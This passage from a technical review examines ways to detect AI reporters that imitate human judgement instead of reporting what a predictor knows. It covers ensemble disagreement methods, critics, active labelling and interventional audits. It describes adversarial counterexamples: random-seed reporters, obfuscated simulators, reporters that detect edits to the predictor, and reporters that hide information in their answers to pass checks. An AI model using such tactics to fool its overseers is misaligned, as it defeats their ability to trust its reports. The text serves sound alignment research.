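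They also tested the original Waterbirds data, in which a few training birds appear on the "wrong" background. A head that recognises backgrounds must contradict the bird labels on those pictures, just as a translator must contradict mistaken human labels. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. In the first three columns of figures, both heads received only bird labels, and in the last three, one head received bird labels and the other background labels. "Worst" is the accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background.

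| Method | Bird | Background | Worst | Bird, both labels | Background, both labels | Worst, both labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, 10% | 88.9 | 74.0 | 53.9 | 87.9 | 89.7 | 54.3 |
| ACE, 50% | 92.8 | 90.7 | 70.9 | 92.5 | 94.8 | 75.6 |
| DivDis | 91.0 | 72.9 | 67.7 | 91.7 | 92.4 | 66.9 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 | 68.7 | 33.1 | 89.6 | 91.8 | 50.3 |
| Ordinary training | 84.7 | 63.1 | 51.1 | – | – | – |

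The most relevant result for reporters is that the 50% version of ACE recovered the background with 90.7% accuracy, although neither head had seen a background label. An experimenter would similarly want to recover a translator without labels for hidden thefts. But the result depended on the assumed mix rate, since the 10% version reached only 74.0%. D-BAT's scores also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 19.4 points for birds when it had only bird labels.

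Daniels and colleagues state two main limits of ACE. It is sensitive to the assumed mix rate, and its heads can disagree because of irrelevant features while still fitting the labels, like the alarm reader. The researchers also applied ACE to language models that had to detect tampered measurements.

They propose choosing the minimum mix rate without labels by running ACE with several values and watching the loss on held-out data, which includes unlabelled new inputs. The loss should stay low until the assumed minimum exceeds the true mix rate, then rise. This signal was very strong on the joined pictures and moderate on Waterbirds and faces, but they used knowledge of the true mix rate to choose their cutoff. The method also assumes that the heads run out of ways to disagree. In the ten-scene example, the translator's penalty rises from 0.02 to 2.78 when $k$ increases from 2 to 5, but the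 contrarian's penalty stays at 0.02. If training finds a contrarian, the loss may stay low even when the assumed rate is too high.

Training is also harder when tampering is rare, because many batches contain no examples of it. The image and text experiments used batches of 64 new inputs. If 1 in 200 new scenes contains a hidden theft, about 73% of batches that size contain none. The pooled version of ACE rounds $k$ up, so even in a batch with no thefts, it would select a scene and train the heads to disagree about it.

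### Dependence on the new inputs and the pretrained model

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues had already found in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) that DivDis and D-BAT each work best at a particular mix rate. On the pictures that joined digits to vehicles, accuracy fell by as much as 30 percentage points as the mix rate moved away from its best value. Neither changing the weight of the disagreement term nor adding models made up for the loss.

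The choice of pretrained network mattered almost as much. On Waterbirds and on photographs of everyday objects, the best network beat the second-best by 10 to 20 points. No network was best on both, and accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image benchmark, did not reliably predict which networks would do well.

The best network can also depend on the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues used D-BAT to train two kinds of network on the same labelled pictures but different sets of unlabelled ones. With one unlabelled set, a simple fully connected network scored 89.2% and an image network called ResNet18 scored 56.7%. With another, the fully connected network scored 55.4% and ResNet18 scored 77.0%. An architecture that works well for reporters on one collection of new scenes may therefore not work on another.

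Adding heads may not avoid these choices, since Benoit and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement beyond two. On Waterbirds, the best D-BAT model's accuracy stayed at 57.1% as the number of models rose from two to five. The best DivDis head's accuracy stayed between about 48% and 52%, and it fell when they trained many more heads.

They also prove that diversity alone guarantees little if the model class can produce any pattern of answers. For $n$ new inputs, there can be $2n-1$ models that all fit the training labels, agree with each other on at most half the new inputs, and are each right on no more than half. With 1,000 new scenes, an experimenter could collect 1,999 reporters that differ this much without finding one that is right about more than 500 scenes. The architecture and pretraining therefore have to favour useful alternatives.

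Two heads may also be too few for reporters. They could be a weaker and a stronger human simulator, which would disagree on many new scenes even though neither is a translator.

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, make a similar objection to methods that train only two models. One of their tasks has four signals that each predict the label. They make the models respond to different small changes in the training inputs, instead of rewarding different answers on new inputs. A second term restricts this to changes that could occur in natural images, because otherwise the models could differ only in how they respond to meaningless pixel noise. This approach would help if hidden thefts are rare, because it does not need new inputs on which the concepts give different answers. But when Lee and colleagues tried an earlier version of it on their altered Waterbirds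 data, it scored 33.4% on the hardest combination, no better than an ordinary ensemble.

Another option is to create the new inputs. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) describes heads for satellite and aerial images that learn the correct labels on clean pictures and disagree on blurred copies. This suits the study's aim of recognising unfamiliar images. Blurring vault footage would not separate a translator from a simulator, because it doesn't create a scene in which a theft looks like a safe diamond.

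### Training a critic against one reporter

An experimenter who already has a reporter can train a single critic that must match the reporter's performance on the training distribution while contradicting it as often as possible on the new inputs. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) calls such critics constrained disagreement classifiers and uses them to test whether new data has changed enough to make a deployed model unreliable.

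For yes-or-no questions, the critic $g$ minimises

$$\sum_{\text{training}}-\log p_g(y_i\mid x_i)\;+\;\lambda\sum_{\text{new}}-\log p_g\big(\text{not } f(x_i)\mid x_i\big),\qquad \lambda=\frac{1}{m+1}$$

where $f$ is the deployed model and $m$ is the number of new inputs. They chose this weight by a counting argument. If matching one training label is worth 1 point and each contradiction is worth $\lambda$, contradicting the model on all $m$ new inputs is worth less than a single training label. The critic should therefore contradict the model only where this costs nothing in training. The same rule works against a translator if the labels contain learnable mistakes.

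The test, called Detectron, compares the critics' success on the new inputs with a baseline from held-out ones:

1. Train a critic against the deployed model on the new inputs.
2. Remove the inputs on which it succeeded, and train another critic on the rest, up to five in all.
3. Record the share of inputs on which any critic succeeded.
4. Repeat the procedure 100 times with held-out samples from the training distribution in place of the new inputs.
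5. Report a harmful shift if the share for the new inputs exceeds 95% of the baseline shares.

The test detected the shift in 97% of trials with ten tumour images from another hospital, compared with 42% for the best existing method. A variant that measures the uncertainty of the combined predictions detected it in 45% of trials with ten heart disease patients, compared with 15%. On photographs that differed only subtly from the training set, detection rose only from 33% to 37%. When Ginsberg and colleagues trained the critics for too long, the critics disagreed with the model on nearly all inputs from both distributions, and the test stopped working.

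*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, by Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), examines the quantity that such critics try to maximise. In its simplest form, the disagreement discrepancy between a reporter $f$ and a critic $g$ is

$$d(f,g)=\Pr_{\text{new}}[g(x)\neq f(x)]-\Pr_{\text{training}}[g(x)\neq f(x)]$$

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) used it to bound a model's error on unlabelled data. If $g$ were the true answer, the first term would be the reporter's error on new inputs and the second its error in training. The error on new inputs is therefore at most the training error plus the largest discrepancy any critic can reach, provided the class of critics contains the true answer. In practice, the bound must also allow for the sample size.

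*ODD* (2025) gives less weight to a critic's disagreement where the new inputs overlap with the training inputs. On artificial two-dimensional data, this brought the estimated limit closer to the model's real accuracy. The same change could help with a vault where most new scenes contain no tampering and resemble the training scenes, because a critic's disagreement with a reporter on those scenes is weak evidence of a real alternative.

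The discrepancy is a count of disagreements, which changes in jumps and gives no gradient, so researchers train with a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss. Marchant and colleagues prove that two common surrogates, including the one from Detectron, can fail when there are more than two possible answers. The critic that minimises the surrogate may not maximise the discrepancy, even with unlimited data and an unrestricted model.

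Suppose a reporter can answer "yes", "no" or "unclear", and it answers "yes" to a kind of scene that is 0.8 times as common in training as among the new inputs. If agreement on training inputs and disagreement on new inputs have equal weight, a critic gains more than it loses by contradicting the reporter on these scenes. But the Detectron surrogate rewards spreading probability evenly over the other answers, so the best critic gives "yes" a probability of 44% and the other two answers 28% each. Its most likely answer is still "yes", so it fails to disagree.

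Marchant and colleagues replace the disagreement term with $-\log(1-p_g(f(x)))$, which only lowers the probability of the reporter's answer. The critic in the example still gives "yes" 44%, but it can now put the other 56% on "no" and disagree with the reporter. They present a proof that minimising the new loss also maximises the true discrepancy, given unlimited data and an unrestricted critic. In this example, however, splitting the 56% evenly among the other answers would give the same loss and leave "yes" as the critic's most probable answer.

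In experiments, the new loss reached the highest discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of data shift and model. It also made Detectron better at recognising a change in heart disease data with five levels of severity. With ten patients, the area under the ROC curve (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect test) rose from 0.821 to 0.908. The old and new losses are equivalent for yes-or-no questions, so a reporter that gives only yes-or-no answers does not need the new one.

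A critic that succeeds against a reporter shows that the training answers are consistent with more than one answer on the disputed scenes, but not that the reporter is wrong. Suppose a critic matches a reporter on every training scene and contradicts it on 30% of the new ones. If no matching critic in the class can contradict it on more, and the class contains one that always answers correctly, the reporter is wrong on at most 30% of the new scenes and may be right on all of them. A critic trained against a human simulator could turn out to be a direct translator, or the other way around. The discrepancy is the same in both cases, because swapping the reporter and the critic does not change how often they disagree.

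## What a disagreement says about imitation

Evidence about which reporter imitates a human has to come from where the reporters disagree and which answer each one gives, because a count of disagreements cannot show this.

### The expected pattern

A human simulator's answers depend only on what a viewer could observe. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* spells out how an ideal human would reach them:

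$$\text{HumanAnswer}(q,\omega)=\text{Answer}\big(q,\;P(s\mid O(s)=\omega)\big)$$

where $q$ is the question, $\omega$ is the observations, $s$ is a possible state of the world, and $O(s)$ is what an observer would see in that state. The human considers every state that would have produced this footage, weighs each by its probability, and answers from the result. Real people also make mistakes.

A direct translator reports what the predictor's internal state shows, which can rule out more possibilities than the footage does. Suppose that state always shows whether the diamond is there, and that viewers are well calibrated, so the diamond is gone in 1% of the scenes where they give theft a 1% chance. The simulator answers that the diamond is safe in all of those scenes, and the translator disagrees in 1 out of 100. Where viewers give theft a 40% chance, the simulator still answers that the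 diamond is safe, and the translator disagrees in 40 out of 100. The two should therefore disagree more often when the footage leaves more doubt.

Viewers fooled by tampering are not well calibrated. The vault's search procedure chooses plans based on their footage, so a theft might be hidden in 30% of the scenes with convincing footage when viewers expect 1%. The reporters would then disagree on 30% of those scenes, far more than the viewers' doubts would predict.

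The Alignment Research Center gives an example in which the split would be especially sharp. A robber steals the diamond while raising a screen in front of the camera, and the screen plays a film of the undisturbed room. On the first attempt the screen takes one second to go up, and on each later attempt it takes half as long. On the tenth, it goes up between two camera frames. The translator answers all ten times that the diamond is gone, while the simulator gives that answer the first nine times and answers "safe" on the tenth.

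If a sample contained both reporters, they would agree on nine attempts and disagree on the tenth, when the tampering becomes invisible. An unrelated training error would be unlikely to begin at exactly that speed, so an experimenter who found the same disagreement in many such series would have good reason to suspect imitation. This is the best case for the method, but it depends on knowing when the tampering becomes invisible, and in an ordinary collection of new scenes the experimenter has only the reporters' answers.

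### The minority cluster

A contest entrant who posts as Thomas proposed a way to use the answers alone. In the discussion of the contest results, Thomas asked whether any entries had trained several reporters and then tried to tell the good ones from the bad. One commenter replied that this differs little from adding a penalty during training, because anyone who can say precisely how to recognise a translator can also train a reporter to be one, usually more efficiently. Another saw an advantage in waiting until after training to judge the reporters, because feedback during training might reward a reporter for deception.

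The entry by Thomas used a rule that works only with many reporters. The reporters are run on random inputs outside the simple training scenes, because translators and imitators should behave differently on those inputs. If training produces imitators more often than translators, the outliers are more likely to be translators. When 94 reporters answer one way and 6 another, the rule picks the 6. It needs no labels for the new inputs, but it does need training to produce a few translators. If training produced more translators than imitators, the rule would pick the imitators.

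Another commenter on the Alignment Research Center's post objected that the reporters would form a great many groups. There are exponentially many ways to modify a human simulator so that it behaves differently only on new inputs. The commenter expected each variant to be so much more likely than the translator that there could be a whole cluster of equivalent variants, each more likely than all the translators combined.

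Suppose, for example, that the chance of training producing a function halves with every extra bit needed to describe it, and that the simulator takes 1,000 bits and the translator 1,200. Suppose there are also 20 optional changes to the simulator, such as "answer no if the plan uses more than 50 motors", which add 5 bits each and affect only new scenes. Combining them gives more than a million variants. Even the variant with all 20 changes takes 1,100 bits, so it is about $10^{30}$ times as likely as the translator.

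If training can produce only these functions, a sample of 100 reporters would contain about 54 plain simulators, 34 with one change, 12 with several, and almost certainly no translator. The sample would have many small groups, and the rule would select from the modified simulators.

Thomas conceded the point and called the idea an "interesting dead end". Thomas went further than the objection, concluding that any single known feature of such models would provide almost no evidence. A solution would then need a prior reason to favour certain reporters, based on their architecture or statistical properties. Thomas limited this conclusion to black-box models with enough parameters to fit the data in many ways.

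The objection depends on simulators being much easier to learn than translators, and neither commenter offered experimental evidence for that. Even if they are, it would mean only that we can't infer a group's honesty from its size. Disagreement could still be useful, because a group could differ from the others in ways that are harder to imitate.

Selecting the reporters in the majority doesn't avoid the problem. Other entrants proposed training reporters on different data or with different seeds and keeping those that agree with the rest. The Alignment Research Center replied that this helps only if the sample already contains translators. If training favours particular simulators, a rule that rewards agreement would favour them too.

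### The random-seed counterexample

Some entrants tried to make training favour translators. A simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage is the same, so they proposed rewarding reporters whose answers are hard to predict, or whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes.

The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's state as a random seed, a source of arbitrary numbers. Such a reporter could work as follows:

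1. From the footage, calculate how likely a human would consider each possible version of events.
2. Convert some of the predictor's internal numbers into one arbitrary number between 0 and 1.
3. Use that number to pick a version of events, with likelier versions covering more of the range.
4. Answer every question as if that version were true.

In training scenes, viewers are sure what happened, so nearly every number selects the correct version of events and the reporter fits the labels. On new scenes, its answers can vary even when the footage is identical. The answers about a scene are still consistent with each other, because they all describe one possible world. If the diamond is missing in that world, the answers can also identify who has it.

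Suppose there are 1,000 new scenes, and the footage in each leaves a 5% chance that the diamond was stolen. The diamond is actually gone in 50 of them. The question asked about each scene is whether the diamond is in the vault.

| Reporter | "No" answers | Correct "no" answers | Disputes with the plain simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain simulator | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct translator | 50 | 50 | 50 |
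| Random-seed reporter | 50 | 2 or 3 on average | 50 |

The translator and the random-seed reporter vary their answers equally often, so a reward for variety cannot favour the translator. A reward for sensitivity could even favour the random-seed reporter, because a tiny change to the predictor's state might change the reporter's arbitrary number and flip its answer. Penalties that train reporters to disagree have the same weakness. If ACE assumed a 5% minimum mix rate for these scenes, pairing the plain simulator with the random-seed reporter would satisfy ACE as well as pairing the simulator with the translator.

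The Alignment Research Center expects that when human simulation is much simpler and faster than translation, simulation with a random seed will be too. If simulation and translation were about equally complex, the random-seed reporter's extra steps could make it harder to learn than the translator.

### Base rates

Ordinary errors can cause most of the disagreements even when the sample contains translators. Suppose the camera misleads viewers in 100 of 10,000 new scenes. If the sample includes both a translator and a simulator, the reporters disagree on all 100. Suppose harmless differences between reporters also cause disagreements on 5% of the other 9,900 scenes, which adds 495. The method then flags 595 scenes, and the camera is misleading in 100 of them, or 17%.

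With a mix rate of $r$ and a harmless dispute rate of $h$, the share of flags that are real is

$$\frac{r}{r+(1-r)h}$$

If the sample contains no translator, only harmless disagreements remain. At a rate of 5% across all 10,000 scenes, they produce about 500 flags, so the total falls only from 595 to 500. None of these flags is evidence of a split between translation and imitation. The table repeats the calculation for other rates.

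| Misleading scenes in 10,000 | Harmless dispute rate | Flags with both reporters | Share that are real | Flags with no translator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 595 | 17% | 500 |
| 100 | 1% | 199 | 50% | 100 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 110 | 91% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 1,450 | 69% | 500 |

An experimenter could estimate the harmless rate from held-out training scenes. With 1,000 of them, the 95% margin of error on a 5% rate is about 1.4 percentage points, which is larger than the roughly 1-point difference between 595 and 500 flags. With 10,000 held-out scenes, the difference would be detectable, but only if the harmless rate stayed the same on new scenes. If it rose from 5% to 6%, a sample with no translator would produce 600 flags, slightly more than the 595 from a sample with both reporters.

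Adding more reporters improves the chance of including a translator but also adds harmless disputes. If the 5% rate came from independent errors among 100 reporters, 1,000 reporters would disagree about roughly 40% of the ordinary scenes. The total would rise to about 4,070 flags, and only 2.5% of them would be real.

One remedy is to ignore any dispute in which only one reporter dissents. With 100 reporters and independent errors, this would cut the harmless disputes from 495 to about 12, so 89% of the flags would be real if the sample contained at least two translators and two simulators. But it would also discard the evidence from a lone translator, and it wouldn't remove disputes caused by a modification that several simulators share.

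Without that remedy, the experimenter needs another feature that helps separate real disputes from harmless ones. Selecting disputes with that feature would raise the share that are real from 17% to 90% only if the feature were about 45 times as common among real disputes as among harmless ones.

### The direction of disagreement

In a dispute over a hidden theft, the simulator should answer "safe" and the translator "gone". But every dispute over a yes-or-no question includes both answers, so which reporter gave which answer is informative only when compared with a human's verdict. The experimenter could show people the disputed scenes and keep those they judge safe. If people judged the scene safe in half of the harmless disputes, about 248 of those would remain alongside the 100 that involve a real theft, whose share would rise from 17% to 29%.

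The filter would miss cases where the diamond is safe but looks stolen. A plan might move it to a safe place before the robbers arrive, so the footage would show an empty pedestal. The translator would then answer "safe" and the simulator "stolen".

A more serious problem is that two imitators can disagree in the expected direction. Some contest entrants proposed training a reporter on judgements from a series of increasingly careful evaluators, hoping it would extrapolate to the truth. The Alignment Research Center objected that the reporter might learn to imitate an evaluator somewhat more careful than any in training, who would still miss some tampering.

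Suppose one reporter imitates a casual viewer and another imitates a trained investigator. In scenes where the casual viewer's imitator answers "safe", the investigator's imitator answers "gone" and may often be right. These disagreements expose the first reporter as an imitator, but they don't show that the second is a translator. If a theft would fool the investigator too, both reporters answer "safe", so comparing their answers doesn't flag the scene.

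### The link to human difficulty

If imitation causes the disputes, they should be more common where people have trouble working out what happened. An experimenter could ask viewers how well they understood each plan, or measure how often viewers disagree with each other. But ordinary models also make more mistakes on complicated, unfamiliar scenes. Suppose the plan is impossible to follow in every misleading scene and in 60% of the harmless disputes. Keeping only those scenes leaves 100 real disputes and 297 harmless ones, so 25% are real. If difficulty and direction were independent among the harmless disputes, using both filters would raise that share to about 40%.

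Viewers' reports of difficulty would miss some of the worst cases, because a perfect replica on the pedestal may look like a simple scene and people could be confident but wrong. A contrarian reporter, which reverses the simulator's answer whenever a plan is unfamiliar, would produce the expected link between disagreement and difficulty without using any information about the diamond.

A stronger version of this test looks for a model of the human inside the reporter. A human simulator has to do much of a human's reasoning, so its internal activity might help another model predict what people believe. These predictions could include answers people were unsure about, which the training labels leave out. The experimenter could compare the reporters on each side of a dispute and suspect the side whose internal activity makes human beliefs easier to predict.

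The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a simulator whose internal workings are obfuscated, or scrambled, so that another model cannot easily reuse them. The centre cites indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique for hiding how a program works while preserving what it does. If simulation is much simpler than translation, even a scrambled simulator might be simpler than the translator.

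A commenter on the Alignment Research Center's post doubted this because the known techniques take so much time and storage. In 2017, scrambling a function that only checks whether 32 inputs are all true took 23.5 minutes and produced an 11.6-gigabyte program. The commenter also argued that networks learn internal values that their own later layers can use, so another network should be able to learn to use them too.

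Another commenter answered that the overhead of scrambling grows only by a constant factor, while the gap between simulation and translation could be arbitrarily large. The commenter agreed that training could probably learn to read a scrambled reporter, but thought the test also requires that recovering the human model from a scrambled simulator be easier than learning to predict humans from scratch. Otherwise, success would be little evidence of what the reporter contained.

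The argument supports treating obfuscation as a worst case, but not expecting it from ordinary training. Looking for a model of the human might therefore expose simulators that weren't trained to hide it. Failing to find one would be weak evidence that the reporter isn't a simulator, and penalizing reporters that fail the test would push training toward scrambling the simulator.

### Dependence on the predictor's state

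An exact human simulator gives the same answer whenever a viewer has the same information. An experimenter could therefore look for pairs of new scenes that no viewer could tell apart because their footage and plans are identical. If a reporter's answers differ within a pair, it is using something the viewer doesn't know.

This rules out an exact simulator, but the random-seed reporter passes easily. A direct translator can also show no difference, because the diamond may be in place in two scenes with different internal states.

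According to the Alignment Research Center, Abram Demski's prize-winning entry used the reporter to edit the predictor's state. The experimenter makes the smallest edit that changes the reporter's answer to one question, reruns the rest of the prediction, and checks whether the reporter's other answers are still plausible. For example, if the edit changes the diamond's reported location to the robber's bag, the reporter's other answers should no longer imply that it is on the pedestal.

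The counterexample is a reporter that checks one fixed part of the predictor for signs of editing. If that part looks normal, the reporter simulates a human. If it looks altered, the reporter treats the alteration as a coded description of the change the experimenter wants, and answers as a human who believed that description would. The smallest edit that changes its answer is an edit to the monitored part, and all its other answers remain plausible.

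In the screen example, the translator's answer stays the same as the screen gets faster, while the simulator's answer suddenly flips. Another test is therefore to suspect whichever reporter changes its answer when the predictor's state has barely changed. But the predictor might store what it knows as sentences, where inserting "not" is a small change that reverses the meaning. The translator would then have to change its answer abruptly, and a simulator could look smoother.

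The largest group of prize winners proposed checking whether a reporter's answers contain useful information. A second model tries to use the answers to reconstruct the predictor's internal state or to predict what happens next. The random-seed reporter's answers depend on that state, but a second model with limited computing power may be unable to reconstruct the state from them.

An imitator can in principle fake usefulness by hiding information in its answers. It could encode part of the predictor's state in its choice of words without changing their meaning. Restricting it to consistent yes-or-no answers would prevent this, but it could still encode information in its answers about details that the footage doesn't settle. In the Alignment Research Center's extreme example, it does so in what it says about the far side of the moon. Experimenters can exclude irrelevant questions, but whenever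 tampering is possible, the footage also fails to settle some relevant ones, including whether anyone tampered with the camera. The centre considered this efficient form of hiding a substantial extra assumption, and it awarded prizes to the proposals that only such hiding could defeat. Usefulness is therefore still better evidence than varied answers alone.

The random-seed reporter can pass all three tests (direction, difficulty and dependence on the predictor's state), so combining them gives limited protection. Where the footage looks safe, this reporter contradicts the plain simulator only by answering "gone". It does so more often when viewers have more doubt, and its answers depend on the predictor's internal state.

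Comparing several dissenting reporters would be more informative. In the 1,000 scenes with 50 thefts, two exact translators would answer "gone" on the same 50 scenes. Two random-seed reporters using unrelated numbers would both answer "gone" on only 2 or 3 scenes on average. A commenter on the Alignment Research Center's post similarly suggested that reporters that hide information would probably do so in different ways, and that training could therefore penalise their differences.

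The same commenter suspected that models trained on each other's notes would eventually converge on a shared code. Reporters fine-tuned from one language model might also use the same internal numbers as that model, and so dissent on the same scenes even if none of them is a translator. Reporters that imitate the same careful investigator would also agree with each other. Agreement among dissenters is therefore good evidence that they aren't answering independently at random, but the experimenter still needs some true answers to tell translators from imitators that share a method.

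## Settling disputed inputs with a few reliable answers

A reliable answer about the vault may require sending someone in to test the stone, so an experimenter can get only a few. Disagreement among the reporters helps the experimenter choose which scenes to check. In the earlier example, the reporters disagreed on 595 of 10,000 new scenes, including all 100 in which the camera misled viewers. An experimenter who checked scenes at random would need 299 checks for a 95% chance of including a misleading one, but only 17 if they chose at random from the disputed scenes.

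### Query by committee

*Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) proposed that a learner should request labels for the inputs on which several models disagree most. The models come from the version space, which is the set of all models that fit every labelled example. This is a Rashomon set with a tolerance of zero. The learner draws an even number of models from it at random, finds an input on which half answer "yes" and half "no", and gets the right answer from a teacher. It then draws new models that fit the enlarged data, and repeats.

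An even split is best because either answer then eliminates about half the version space. If a share $p$ of the models answers "yes", the expected information from the teacher's reply, in bits, is

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This is 1 bit for an even split, the most a yes-or-no answer can give. Seung and colleagues illustrate the gain with a guessing game in which the learner must find a number between 0 and 1 and the teacher replies only "higher" or "lower". Ten questions that each halve the remaining interval reduce it to about 0.001. Ten random questions leave an interval of about 0.17 on average, because most of them fall where the answer is already known.

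The formula also reveals a weakness in using this method to detect imitation. If 1 reporter in 100 is a translator, a scene where it contradicts the rest has an expected value of only 0.08 bits, so the method prioritises evenly split scenes. It treats every reporter as equally likely to be right, even though a single reply in the translator's favour would eliminate the other 99.

Freund, Seung and colleagues analysed a version with two models in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm* (1997). The learner looks at random unlabelled inputs, draws two models for each, and asks for the answer only if they differ. It stops after enough consecutive agreements. For an error rate of 1% and a reliability of 95%, it needs about 420 in a row if it hasn't yet asked for an answer, and about 900 after ten answers. They proved that the error falls exponentially with the number of answers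 for some kinds of model, including simple linear classifiers.

They also showed that information gain alone is a poor guide to which questions to ask. If a learner has to locate two numbers and each question concerns only one of them, it could gain a full bit every time by asking about the first, yet never improve its predictions about the second. Similarly, questions about dim footage might eliminate half the reporters each time without testing how any of them handle tampering. Drawing questions from a random stream of inputs avoids this, because each kind of input then comes up in proportion to how often it occurs.

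The proofs assume that the teacher makes no mistakes, that the true rule is in the version space, and that the learner can draw models from the whole space. Nobody can draw neural reporters this way. If every reporter in a sample were an exact human simulator, the procedure would record 420 agreements and stop without asking any questions.

### Labelling the most disputed inputs

DivDis, which trains several heads to give statistically independent answers on new inputs, has a second stage that chooses between them. Lee and colleagues give each new input $x$ the score

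$$\sum_{i\ne j}|f_i(x)-f_j(x)|$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the prediction of head $i$. They obtain labels for the inputs with the highest scores and keep the head that gets the most of them right. Their standard set-up uses two heads and 16 labels.

On the pictures that joined a digit to a vehicle, one label was enough to find the better head. In tests where an irrelevant feature matched the label perfectly in training, DivDis with 4 labels beat two other methods that used 128. One added the labelled pictures to ordinary training, and the other used them to retrain a network's last layer. Labelling random inputs was less efficient than labelling the most disputed ones, but it lets an experimenter collect the labels before training any heads.

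Such a small number of labels is enough because the first stage has already narrowed the choice to two heads. If neither head has learned the right feature, the labels can't supply it, as happened with the ordinary ensemble on Waterbirds.

If one reporter is an exact translator and the other an exact simulator, one reliable answer to any disputed input identifies the translator. If the source of answers is wrong 10% of the time, going with the majority of three answers selects the wrong reporter about 2.8% of the time, and the majority of five about 0.9%. These figures assume that mistakes are independent, so they don't apply when, for example, five inspectors all make the same mistake because they trust the same hacked camera.

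Lee and colleagues also suggest choosing between heads without new labels by looking at which part of a training picture each head relies on. For one joined picture, a heat map showed that one head used the digit and the other used the vehicle. Doing the same for reporters would require knowing which parts of the predictor's state represent the diamond and which represent the footage.

### Committees of near-optimal trees

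A later paper, *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (Nguyen, Hoffman and McCormick, 2025), builds the committee from a complete Rashomon set of sparse decision trees, which it lists using TreeFARMS. Many of these trees give identical answers, so UNREAL, the paper's method, groups the trees that agree on every unlabelled input and keeps one from each group. It then obtains the label of the input that splits the remaining trees most evenly, adds that label to the training data, and lists the Rashomon set again.

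They compared UNREAL with a committee of 100 randomised trees (a random forest), with random labelling, and with a variant of UNREAL that keeps the duplicates. The five data sets covered flowers, two artificial logic puzzles, reoffending and restaurant coupons, and they repeated each comparison between 15 and 100 times. UNREAL and its variant, both committees of near-optimal trees, led to more accurate predictions than the random forest, by up to 20% on one of the puzzles. The variant was sometimes slightly better than UNREAL. In the abstract, they also claim faster convergence in theory, but they leave the proof to future work.

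Running time is the main obstacle. An average run took about 3 minutes on the flower data but more than 8 hours on the reoffending data, even after the experimenters cut that data set to 200 people.

Grouping identical models would help a lone translator. If 99 exact simulators counted as one reporter, the committee would have two members, and any disagreement between them would be a tie. But simulators with scattered errors rarely match on every scene, so most would stay separate and could still outvote the translator.

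*REALITrees* (Nguyen, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor method that keeps all the trees and gives the more accurate ones more weight. Each tree's vote is proportional to $e^{-\beta L}$, where $L$ is the tree's loss and $\beta$ controls how quickly the weight falls as loss rises. Across 20 benchmarks and some artificial data, this method did better than randomised committees, particularly when labels were moderately noisy.

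The same weighting could leave a translator with almost no influence. Suppose human mistakes give the translator a loss of 0.02 and the simulator a loss of zero. With $\beta=1$, the translator has 98% of the simulator's weight. With $\beta=500$, the highest value that Nguyen and colleagues tried when tuning the method on artificial data, it has about 1/22,000 of the simulator's weight. Disagreement between the two would then have little effect on the committee's measured disagreement.

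### Interventional Separation Selection

A learner that questions only disputed inputs also needs to know when it can stop. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, give a stopping rule with an exact guarantee. Their method, Interventional Separation Selection or ISS, uses interventions, in which the experimenter changes something and watches the result. Each intervention has a cost that measures how far it departs from what the experimenter originally observed. ISS works as follows:

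1. Keep every candidate model that fits the observed data.
2. Find an allowed intervention, with a cost of at most $R$, for which two remaining candidates predict different results. By default, choose the cheapest.
3. Carry it out on the real system and discard the candidates that predicted the wrong result.
4. Repeat until no allowed intervention within the cost limit separates any two remaining candidates.

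If the real system is among the original candidates, every survivor agrees with it on every allowed intervention of cost up to $R$, including those nobody carried out. The real system always predicts its own results correctly, so ISS never discards it. It is therefore one of the survivors, which all agree with each other at the end.

If the observed results are accurate, this certificate holds with certainty, not just with high probability. An auditor can check the stopping condition without knowing which survivor is the real system. The survivors may still work differently inside, and may disagree about interventions that cost more than $R$.

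The guarantee requires a search through every candidate that fits the data. If the experimenter compares only a sample, the real system may be missing from it, and a candidate outside the sample may still disagree with the survivors. Khanzadeh and colleagues instead use integer programming, which can show that no two candidates in the whole set differ. In their main experiment, 72 numbers describe each candidate, and the set is infinite. No comparable search exists for all the neural reporters that fit a set of labels, so agreement among 100 trained reporters doesn't guarantee that the rest agree.

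#### The digit images

The experiment used pictures of three handwritten digits, each in a colour between green and red. The first digit is a pointer that selects the second digit if the pointer is below 5 and the third digit otherwise. The correct label is "yes" if the selected digit is 5 or more. In the observed pictures, digits of 5 or more were always close to red and smaller ones close to green, so a network could get every label right by using either shape or colour.

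Ordinary image networks trained on 60,000 such pictures made no errors on held-out ones. Khanzadeh and colleagues then recoloured single digits or swapped them for others, and the networks' answers differed from the shape-based labels on 26% of these edits. A rule based only on colour would differ on about 27%, so the networks had evidently learned to use colour. More data of the same kind could not have corrected this, because the colour and shape rules fit the observed pictures equally well. Since the two rules differ on about 27% of edits, any learner trained only on those pictures must be wrong on at least 13% of edits under one rule or the other. When one digit in ten had a random colour during training, the disagreement with the shape-based labels fell to 3%.

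ISS then audited 18 networks in which a separate section processed each digit and output a single number. The candidates were different accounts of how that number depends on shape and colour. With a cost limit of 0.5, which allowed moderate colour changes, each picture had about 212 possible edits on average. ISS needed an average of 13.6 edits to certify the network's response to all the possible edits within a small tolerance. The total cost of the edits it used averaged 4.0, compared with 33.9 when the auditor chose edits at random and used the same stopping rule.

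For 15 of the networks, the candidates included the true account for 96% of the pictures. Every certificate for those pictures was correct, in 1,728 runs across several settings. For the other 4%, where the true account was missing, 12% of the certificates were void, meaning that a surviving candidate was wrong about at least one intervention the certificate covered.

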